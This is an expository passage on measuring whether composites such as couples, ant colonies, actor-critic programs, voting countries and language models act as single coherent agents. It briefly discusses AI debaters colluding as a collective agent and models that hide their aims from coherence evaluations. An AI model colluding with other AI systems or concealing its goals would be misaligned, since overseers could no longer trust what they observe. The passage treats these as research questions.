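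The two friends are one agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first mover rationality, and it leads both friends to the park. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* makes the opposite error. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with the same utility function, and considered it a mistake when the procedure assigned all the decisions to one agent.

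### An actor and a critic

The main example is a common kind of learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's utility rises as its prediction error falls. Neither part has the true reward as its utility, but the program as a whole seems to pursue it.

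This caused problems for researchers who use such diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. According to Kenton and colleagues, Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one reasonable-looking diagram treats only the critic as an agent. That diagram wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence the world or its reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser diagram with one agent that maximises reward, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the coarser diagram is a strong abstraction of the original.

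Suppose the program controls a robot that can turn left or right. Turning left takes it to the kitchen with probability 0.2, and turning right takes it there with probability 0.7. Otherwise it ends up in the garden. At first the chance of a reward is 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the garden, and then someone swaps the two chances.

| | Critic's prediction for left | Critic's prediction for right | Actor's choice |
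|---|---|---|---|
| Reward mostly in the kitchen | 0.26 | 0.66 | Right |
| Reward mostly in the garden | 0.74 | 0.34 | Left |

For example, the first prediction is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. An accurate critic always predicts the expected reward, so the actor chooses exactly as a single maximiser of true reward would, whatever the probabilities are. The proof consists of checking this for every change to the world.

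The single-agent model leaves out the critic, so it covers changes to the robot's surroundings but not changes to the critic. For example, it cannot represent a programmer making the critic overrate the garden.

The result also requires the critic to predict correctly even for actions the actor never takes, which minimising the prediction error does not guarantee. Suppose the reward is mostly in the kitchen, and the critic correctly predicts 0.26 for left but wrongly predicts 0 for right. The actor turns left, where the critic's prediction is already as good as it can be, so neither changes. The pair gets 0.26 when it could have had 0.66. Real programs of this kind have to try unpromising actions occasionally to avoid getting stuck.

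### When a group cannot become an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if two conditions hold:

- Each member's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The translation never merges different observations on which the group's decision depends.

The first condition is intuitive, since a group is unlikely to adapt if its members never do. A night watchman who rings a bell for every red car and no others shows why the proposition also needs the second. Suppose the simple model records only whether a car has passed. If 90 per cent of cars are red one week and 10 per cent the next, he appears to ring for 90 per cent of cars and then for 10 per cent. He seems to have adapted his policy to the traffic, although his rule has not changed.

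Results like this could help with a safety method in which AI systems debate each other and a judge relies on them being real opponents. The method could fail if the debaters formed a collective agent with its own goal. The proposition is only a first step towards ruling that out, because debaters that learn from each other do not meet the first condition.

### Five countries and three voting rules

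Jørgensen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. In the detailed model, the result is an equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens. The simple model has only five agents, one for each country, whose utility functions have the same form with country-level numbers A, B and D.

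The researchers compared three voting rules:

- *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves*: citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make honesty their best policy.
- *Median voting*: the country adopts the median vote.
- *Random dictator*: a citizen drawn at random decides for the country.

They then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution, a, by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. In the simple model, a country's choice depends only on the ratios A/B and D/B. They estimated D/B from how each country reacted when only the other countries' citizens changed. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to convert changes in the citizens' tastes into a value of A/B for each country.

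The measure of collective agency is how well the five-agent model predicts pollution after each of 500 new changes. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay the same. Errors are averaged over the 500 changes and summed across countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
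| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first rule, each country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the single-agent description is exact, and the small remaining error comes from the network. Median voting doesn't guarantee an exact description, but the median also responds to the citizens' tastes in a regular way.

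Under the third rule, pollution depends heavily on who becomes dictator, which the network can't predict. The researchers gave it the average of the citizens' own d/b ratios to help, but it still did worse than the baseline. Once the draw is known, however, each country perfectly maximises its dictator's utility. The dictator's identity is a hidden state, like the division of wealth in a market. The low score therefore reflects how hard the countries are to predict, not a lack of coherent aims after the draw.

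The two high scores are also weaker evidence of agency than they seem. The network's input includes the changes to all 1,000 citizens, and it can output a separate A/B for each of the five countries. Setting each country's A/B to 2q + 2(D/B)Q reproduces any pollution levels exactly, so even a country that polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less could fit the model perfectly. The experiment distinguishes predictable voting rules from random ones, but it hardly tests whether the predictable ones produce agents.

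A harder test would make each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country reacts when only its neighbours change. Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism and present the simulation as a proof of concept.

### What the verdict depends on

Whether a group passes depends partly on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out a real decision, their procedure will label that decision's direct effects as decisions. If the model omits the purchasing manager's order, for example, the procedure may label the delivery of steel as a decision.

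Whether an ant colony counts as an agent can depend on how it is modeled. Suppose every ant follows fixed rules. If the model includes the scouts' findings among the things the colony observes, the colony has one fixed policy for turning findings into a choice of nest, and it is no more an agent than the thermostat. If the model omits the findings and treats the quality of the sites as a mechanism in the environment, the colony's choice changes whenever the sites do, and the colony may count as an agent. Including the evolution of the ants' rules could also change the result, as including the designers did for the thermostat.

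The notion of rationality also matters, as the example of the two friends showed. Jørgensen and colleagues allow the observer to use looser notions, such as coming within a small margin of the best response. This is realistic for people and learning programs, but a sufficiently loose notion would count any behaviour as rational. The observer should therefore choose the notion before looking at the group's behaviour.

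Real groups will almost never match a single agent exactly, so the observer must also decide how much error to accept. The theory doesn't set a threshold, and Jørgensen and colleagues think the right measure of error depends on the purpose. Accuracy also depends on the range of changes considered. In the simulation, the value of a started between 0.35 and 0.65 and fell by at most 0.1. A country that looks like one agent under such mild taxes might split into factions under a severe tax.

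False beliefs also make a group's goals harder to infer from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses behaviour against the agent's beliefs as well as the facts. A firm that builds a factory in a dying town may seem indifferent to profit when it in fact trusted a bad forecast. An observer who knows about the forecast will be much better at predicting where the firm will build its next factory.

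*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The verdict does depend on an observer's choices, but this conclusion goes too far if it means that any verdict is as good as another. Once an observer has fixed the variables, the changes and the acceptable error, whether the predictions come true no longer depends on the observer. Two observers who make different choices may both be right, just as a road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be accurate.

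### A commitment to rational unity

In *The Bounds of Agency*, the philosopher Carol Rovane (1998) proposed that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieve overall rational unity within a point of view, a criterion that does not rest on prediction. Someone with this commitment tries to remove contradictions among their beliefs, rank their aims, and act on everything they think, taken together. Bayne (2000), in a review of the book, describes this commitment as unifying separate thoughts and actions into one person. On this view, a group of human beings who share such a commitment can be a person, and one human being can contain several persons.

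The two criteria give different results for the countries that use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. The single-agent model describes each country exactly, but by Rovane's criterion none of them is an agent. The citizens only report what they want, and a formula adds up the reports. Nobody has agreed to reconcile the citizens' reasons, so if a neighbour complained that a country's pollution contradicted its promises, no one would be committed to treating that as a problem.

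The predictive test and Rovane's criterion can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the members of a housing cooperative have sincerely agreed to pool their reasons and act on what those reasons jointly support, but they are bad at it. In March they refuse to borrow money for a new roof because they want to avoid debt, and in May they borrow money for solar panels. A builder can predict their next decision better by finding out who will be at the meeting than by asking what the cooperative wants, so by the predictive test it is better to describe the members separately. By Rovane's criterion the cooperative can still be one agent, because the members can be committed to acting on their pooled reasons without succeeding. When a tenant points out the contradiction, they accept that they must explain it or change one of the decisions.

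The predictive test is better for forecasting pollution, while Rovane's criterion is better for deciding whether to reason with a group or hold it to its word. But an observer can find out whether a group has this commitment only by watching what it does, particularly when someone exposes a contradiction. If the cooperative reliably reopens its decisions when that happens, the observer can predict that too. A causal model that included tenants' complaints might then describe the cooperative quite well as one agent, while a model that included only its loans would not.

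## Measuring how close a composite comes to coherence

Since the 1960s, economists have used purchase records to measure how far a buyer's choices are from those of a single utility maximiser. They compare what the buyer bought with what the same money could have bought instead. The method is the same for a person, a family or a computer program. It doesn't require a model of a group's members, so it can be applied to a housing cooperative even when only its accounts are available.

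### What purchases reveal

A household that buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another reveals that it finds the first at least as good. If the other basket was cheaper, the preference is strict, because the household could have had that basket and something more. A record of purchases is consistent if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict one leads from a basket back to itself. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function that favours having more fits all the choices.

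Suppose a household makes these purchases:

| | Apple | Loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $5 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the household turned down the five apples, although they would have cost 5 dollars less than the mixed basket it bought. In week 2 it paid 10 dollars for the five apples when the mixed basket cost 8. Each choice reveals a strict preference, and the two preferences contradict each other.

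Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious this is. Choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count a basket as revealed preferred only if the alternative would have cost no more than the share e of what the household spent. At e = 0.9 the limit is 9 dollars, so both comparisons still count and the contradiction remains. Just below e = 0.8 the limit falls under 8 dollars, the comparison in week 2 drops out, and the record is consistent. The index is the highest value below which no contradiction remains, which *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) states as

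index = sup { e : the record is consistent when x is revealed preferred to y only if e × p·x ≥ p·y },

where p·x is the cost of basket x at the prices at which the household bought it. Here the index is 0.8. The household's choices make sense only if we allow that it may waste up to a fifth of its budget. A consistent record has an index of 1. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, calls this arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality.

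The index depends only on the smallest change that removes the contradiction, so it ignores the larger gap in week 1. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a money pump index, which measures how much a trader could gain from the whole cycle. The trader buys five apples for 5 dollars at week 1 prices and sells them to the household for 10 in week 2. He also buys the mixed basket for 8 dollars in week 2 and sells it to the household for 10 when the old prices return. He makes 7 dollars for every 20 the household spends, so the money pump index is 0.35. In real data the losses can be much smaller. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) explains that a score of 0.059 means that a trader could extract 5.9 per cent of spending on average. It also describes Mark Dean and Daniel Martin's minimum cost index, which adds up the dollar gaps in the cheapest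 set of comparisons that must be discarded to remove the contradiction. For the household that is 2 dollars out of 20, or 0.1.

Afriat's index can miss a contradiction. If a loaf had cost 1.50 dollars in week 2, the mixed basket would have cost exactly 10 dollars, the same as the five apples. The household's choices would still conflict, because it turned down the five apples in week 1 when they were much cheaper. But even the slightest budget cut would put the mixed basket out of reach in week 2 and remove the conflict, so the index is 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out this flaw and recommends measures of the money an adversary could extract, which are positive exactly when the axiom fails. In this example, the trader would still gain 5 dollars on the apples.

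A perfect score is also weak evidence of coherence if the household never had a chance to contradict itself. If prices stay the same and its income rises every year, it could not have afforded this year's basket last year, so almost anything it buys is consistent.

### How much conflict a good score can hide

We can check these measures on the market for apples and bread, because we know its traders' preferences. Trader A spends 80 per cent of her money on apples and trader B spends 80 per cent on bread, so the market's choices depend on which of them is richer. When both goods cost a dollar each, the market's baskets before and after the traders' bet both cost 100 dollars, so neither choice reveals a strict preference. The index is therefore 1, even though the market is not indifferent between the baskets.

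A contradiction can appear only if prices change too. Suppose apples cost 2 dollars and bread costs 1 in the first week, and apples cost 1 and bread costs 2 in the second. The traders always have 100 dollars between them, and A is richer when apples are expensive.

| A's share of the wealth | First basket | Second basket | Cost of the other basket | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, then 25% | 32.5 apples, 35 loaves | 35 apples, 32.5 loaves | $102.50 | 1 |
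| 80%, then 20% | 34 apples, 32 loaves | 32 apples, 34 loaves | $98 | 0.98 |
| 100%, then 0% | 40 apples, 20 loaves | 20 apples, 40 loaves | $80 | 0.80 |

Half the wealth can change hands without producing any inconsistency. The price change pushes the market towards whatever is cheap, and this outweighs the shift in power towards the trader who likes what is expensive. So a high index is only weak evidence that a composite has one stable set of aims, while a low index is much better evidence that it does not.

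### Couples and single people

Households are a good place to look for such effects because economists can compare two-person composites with people living alone. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, did this using a series of Canadian household spending surveys. They tested symmetry, a condition on how purchases respond to prices, rather than calculating Afriat's index. Suppose the price of a loaf of bread rises by a cent, the household gets just enough extra money to be as well off as before, and it then buys one more apple a year. If the household maximises one utility function, a one-cent rise in the price of an apple, with the same kind of compensation, must make it buy one more loaf a year.

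The data were compatible with symmetry for single people but not for couples. The result for single people makes faulty surveys or badly chosen equations a less likely explanation for the couples' failure.

Browning and Chiappori then tested a model in which each partner has their own utility function and the couple always reaches a Pareto optimal arrangement. Such a couple maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, but the weights may shift with prices and incomes. A price change therefore has an extra effect on purchases by shifting the weights, and in a couple this effect always has the same pattern. If giving one partner slightly more weight means buying two more apples and one loaf fewer, then the extra effect of any price change that raises that partner's weight is to add apples and remove loaves in that proportion. For a household of k members, the table of price responses is a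 symmetric table plus one of rank k − 1, where rank is the number of independent patterns. An economist could thus estimate from purchases alone how many members influence the household's decisions, much as the order dimension gives the size of the smallest committee that fits a ranking.

The couples' spending was compatible with this model. That is weaker evidence than the failure of symmetry, because the model allows more spending patterns and so is harder to refute. Still, one would expect this result if a couple is a composite whose members bargain efficiently.

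Couples also failed a test of income pooling. A household with one utility function cares about its total income but not about who receives it. This is hard to test because partners who earn more usually differ in other ways. A woman with a new job may buy more clothes because she needs them for work, not because she has gained influence at home.

A reform in the United Kingdom in the late 1970s avoided this problem by transferring a substantial child allowance to wives, whatever the couple's tastes or jobs. In 1997 Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales used the Family Expenditure Survey to compare what families bought before and after, and found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's. A later analysis of individual households found shifts that favoured mothers and children at the expense of fathers, but no similar shifts among married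 couples without children, which makes a change in fashion a less likely explanation.

Whether a family acts as one agent or two matters in practice to a government that wants to help children. If families pooled their income, it would make no difference whose name was on the cheque.

### Ant colonies and decoys

Biologists test consistency by adding an option that no chooser should want. *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (Edwards and Pratt, 2009) describes such a test on colonies of a tiny acorn ant, *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, that were looking for a new home. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, nest A had a dark interior, which suggests thick walls, but a large entrance that is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies split roughly equally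 between the two nests.

The researchers then added decoys, but these had no effect on the colonies. One decoy was a nest like B but even brighter inside. It was clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, because its entrance was smaller than A's. An animal that compares options with each other may start to prefer B to A because B does well against the decoy. Honeybees and hummingbirds make this kind of mistake when choosing between sources of nectar, and so did the diner who switched from fruit to a small cake when a large cake appeared on the menu.

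With only 26 colonies, chance would typically move the split by about ten percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected a small effect. The direct comparison of single ants with colonies in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) is more convincing. Isolated ants and whole colonies faced the same difficult choice between two nests. The isolated ants switched their preference after experiencing an unattractive decoy, while the colonies' preferences stayed the same.

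A colony's advantage seems to come from how little each ant knows. An ant typically knows only one site, so it can't make the misleading comparison, and it recruits nestmates according to how good that site seems. The colony compares the sites through the streams of recruits to each one.

This differs from the familiar advantage of averaging. If three people are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other, their majority vote is wrong only 10.4 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help if a decoy misleads all three in the same way. The colony avoids this shared error because of how it divides up the information, not because of how many ants it has.

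Human groups, by contrast, can be less coherent than their members. The three directors were each consistent, but their majority votes formed a cycle. In Jackson and Yariv's experiment, hardly any of the people who chose for a group were consistent over time. So a group may be more or less coherent than its members, depending on how it combines their preferences.

In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) used a mathematical model to explain why some collectives fail where ants succeed. Commitment to each option grows as the individuals already there attract others, and decays at a constant rate. If the attraction is weak, the collective always settles into the same state, with more individuals at the best option than at any other. If it is strong, several outcomes are stable, and the collective can settle on a worse option that gained an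 early lead.

The best strength of attraction rises with the number of options. A collective tuned to choose among four options may therefore do badly with two, and adding a useless option can change how often it picks the best one. Slime moulds, single-celled organisms that build tubes to their food, have strong feedback and change their preferences when researchers add options. Nicolis and colleagues suggest that acorn ants avoid such changes because their feedback is weak, with each scout leading only one nestmate at a time. But the real process is more complicated, because the ants start carrying each other once enough have gathered at a site.

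According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, ant colonies outperformed single ants when it was hard to tell which nest was darker, but single ants did better when it was easy.

A colony can be immune to decoys and still lack fixed preferences. In a later experiment with a related species, described in Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*, Sasaki and Pratt let 54 colonies choose between nests with small entrances and nests with dark interiors. They then gave 26 of the colonies choices in which entrance size mattered and the other 28 choices in which light mattered. When the colonies faced the original kind of choice again, those that had been choosing by light gave light more weight, and ASU News' *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* reports that those that had been choosing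 by entrance size ranked light lower. Two colonies facing the same nests could therefore choose differently because of their past. This is path dependence of the kind found in markets, though it may be sensible, since a feature that recently distinguished good nests from bad ones may do so again.

### Intelligence and the "hot mess"

Researchers can directly compare the choices that ants and couples make, but comparing an ant with a government is harder. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to do so as part of an argument about AI. He reasoned that pursuing a single well-defined goal severely constrains behaviour, and that this constraint should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

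Sohl-Dickstein's survey asked one set of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate set to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the entities that the first set judged more intelligent were judged less coherent by the second. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub did not think the argument strong enough to support the conclusion, and notes that Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends. There is also a simpler explanation for the rankings. A large company does many more things than a worm, and newspapers report its quarrels, so people have more chances to notice it contradicting itself.

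In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, measured incoherence instead of relying on opinions. They gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is bias squared plus variance.

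Suppose two models are each supposed to give the answer 0, and each gives one of two wrong or right answers equally often.

| | Answers | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2 or 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Stronger model | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The researchers usually took at least 30 samples for each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by median reasoning length, the answers with longer reasoning were more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

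Model size had mixed effects on coherence. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became less incoherent, while their errors on the hardest questions tended to become more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

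Averaging answers from o4-mini made the variance inversely proportional to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. In the table, averaging ten answers from the stronger model would cut its variance to 0.1 and its error-incoherence to about 0.09. A composite made of copies of one model can therefore be much more coherent than any single copy. But Hägele and colleagues note that averaging seldom works for actions in the world, because one usually can't reset the world and try again.

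The table also illustrates the main objection to the measure. The stronger model is no more erratic than the weaker one, since both have a variance of 1, yet its score is five times as high because its bias is lower. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives extreme examples. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfect and almost completely "incoherent", while a rock, which always does the same thing, would be perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the score is relative and that a model can have a lower error and a higher score. But then a high score alone can't show that a model is unlikely to pursue a harmful goal consistently. The critic adds that the paper largely assumes away models that hide their aims. The answer to a science question might not matter to such a model's goal, so its answers could vary while the goal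 stayed fixed.

Error-incoherence also differs from violating the axioms. The firm that paid to go round its cycle of offices would have zero variance if it made the same trades every time, even though no utility function fits those trades. Alice and Bob's composite, which tosses a coin to decide who gets an indivisible cake, would have high variance even though it follows the plan they both chose.

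### What language models say they prefer

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, uses a notion of coherence closer to decision theory's. It tests whether a language model's stated choices across many scenarios fit one utility function, and reports that the fit improves as models become more capable. On this basis, it claims that large models develop value systems of their own rather than merely repeating opinions.

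If the result holds up, it counts against a simple version of the hot mess theory. But the two findings are compatible, because a model may rank outcomes consistently when asked and still act erratically over a long task, just as a person can have clear views about health and eat irregularly.

It is more doubtful that consistent answers show a value system. A model that had learned to repeat the most common opinion on every question would also look consistent wherever common opinion forms a ranking, and a more capable model would be better at repeating it. Forced choices also hide incomplete preferences. An interviewer who makes the pizza committee name either mushroom or pepperoni will record a preference the committee doesn't have. The interviewer would miss this without also trying a small bonus on one of the options. Averaging repeated answers can make a model look steadier than it is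 in any single conversation. Better evidence would come from choices with consequences, such as whether a model will give something up in one task to get what it said it preferred.

Tests that give a model a budget to spend are harder to pass by reciting opinions. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied Afriat's index to purchases by a language model, and *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026) proposes Afriat's theorem as a general way to evaluate AI models. Evaluators don't need to know the right answers, because the test only compares a model's choices with each other. *Revealed Rationality* also proposes using such measures in training to make models more consistent. That could make a model harder to exploit, but a high score would then be poor evidence about how the model's aims arose, since its developers would have trained it to score well.

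### Where to draw the line

There is no threshold on any of these measures at which a collection of parts becomes one agent. Economists often treat an efficiency index of 0.95 as close enough to consistency. In the market for apples and bread, the index falls to 0.95 when A's share of the wealth swings between 83 and 17 per cent, but the market's members, their tastes and their way of trading are the same whether that share peaks at 82 or 84 per cent.

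Ngo's subagents have no natural boundary either, because a stricter standard of consistency makes them smaller. Browning and Chiappori's test divides a couple into two people and leaves a single person whole, but a more sensitive test might also divide the single person, perhaps into a planner and several doers. The only subagents left under a strict enough standard would be parts too simple to be inconsistent.

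A cut-off can be more than a convention in two ways. First, it can depend on the household's surroundings. If exploiting a household costs a trader 10 per cent of the household's budget, a household with a money pump index of 0.059 loses nothing, while one with an index of 0.35 may be ruined. The trader's costs then separate harmless from harmful inconsistency, and the cut-off falls when trading becomes cheaper.

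The choice of cut-off also matters less if there is a wide gap in the data. Suppose a researcher raises the required consistency from 0.80 to 0.99 and a family of four divides into the same four people throughout. The exact cut-off within that range then makes no difference, and the division probably corresponds to something in the family. If the members regroup with every small change in the cut-off, the groups are products of the cut-off. No published test has shown that minds have such a gap. A family's members can also be identified by other means, so the data on couples are more informative than any data on an individual's inner conflicts.

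Even an exact measure of consistency would not show whether a composite is one agent. A household in which one partner makes every decision would pass the tests of both symmetry and income pooling, and so would one whose members always agree. Among economists who model the family as a single maximiser, Paul Samuelson assumed a consensus and Gary Becker relied on a dominant member. The two kinds of household could make identical purchases, so no index computed from purchases can distinguish them. Yet the household with a dominant partner might as well be described as one agent and several people who obey that agent.

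Inconsistency doesn't prove that something isn't a single agent either. A lone ant that falls for a decoy is still one agent, and so is a shopper with an efficiency index of 0.8. If someone shows the shopper that she bought both apples and bread when they were expensive, she can see that she made both purchases, wasted her own money, and has to shop differently herself. If trader A and trader B looked at the same accounts, neither would find a mistake to correct.
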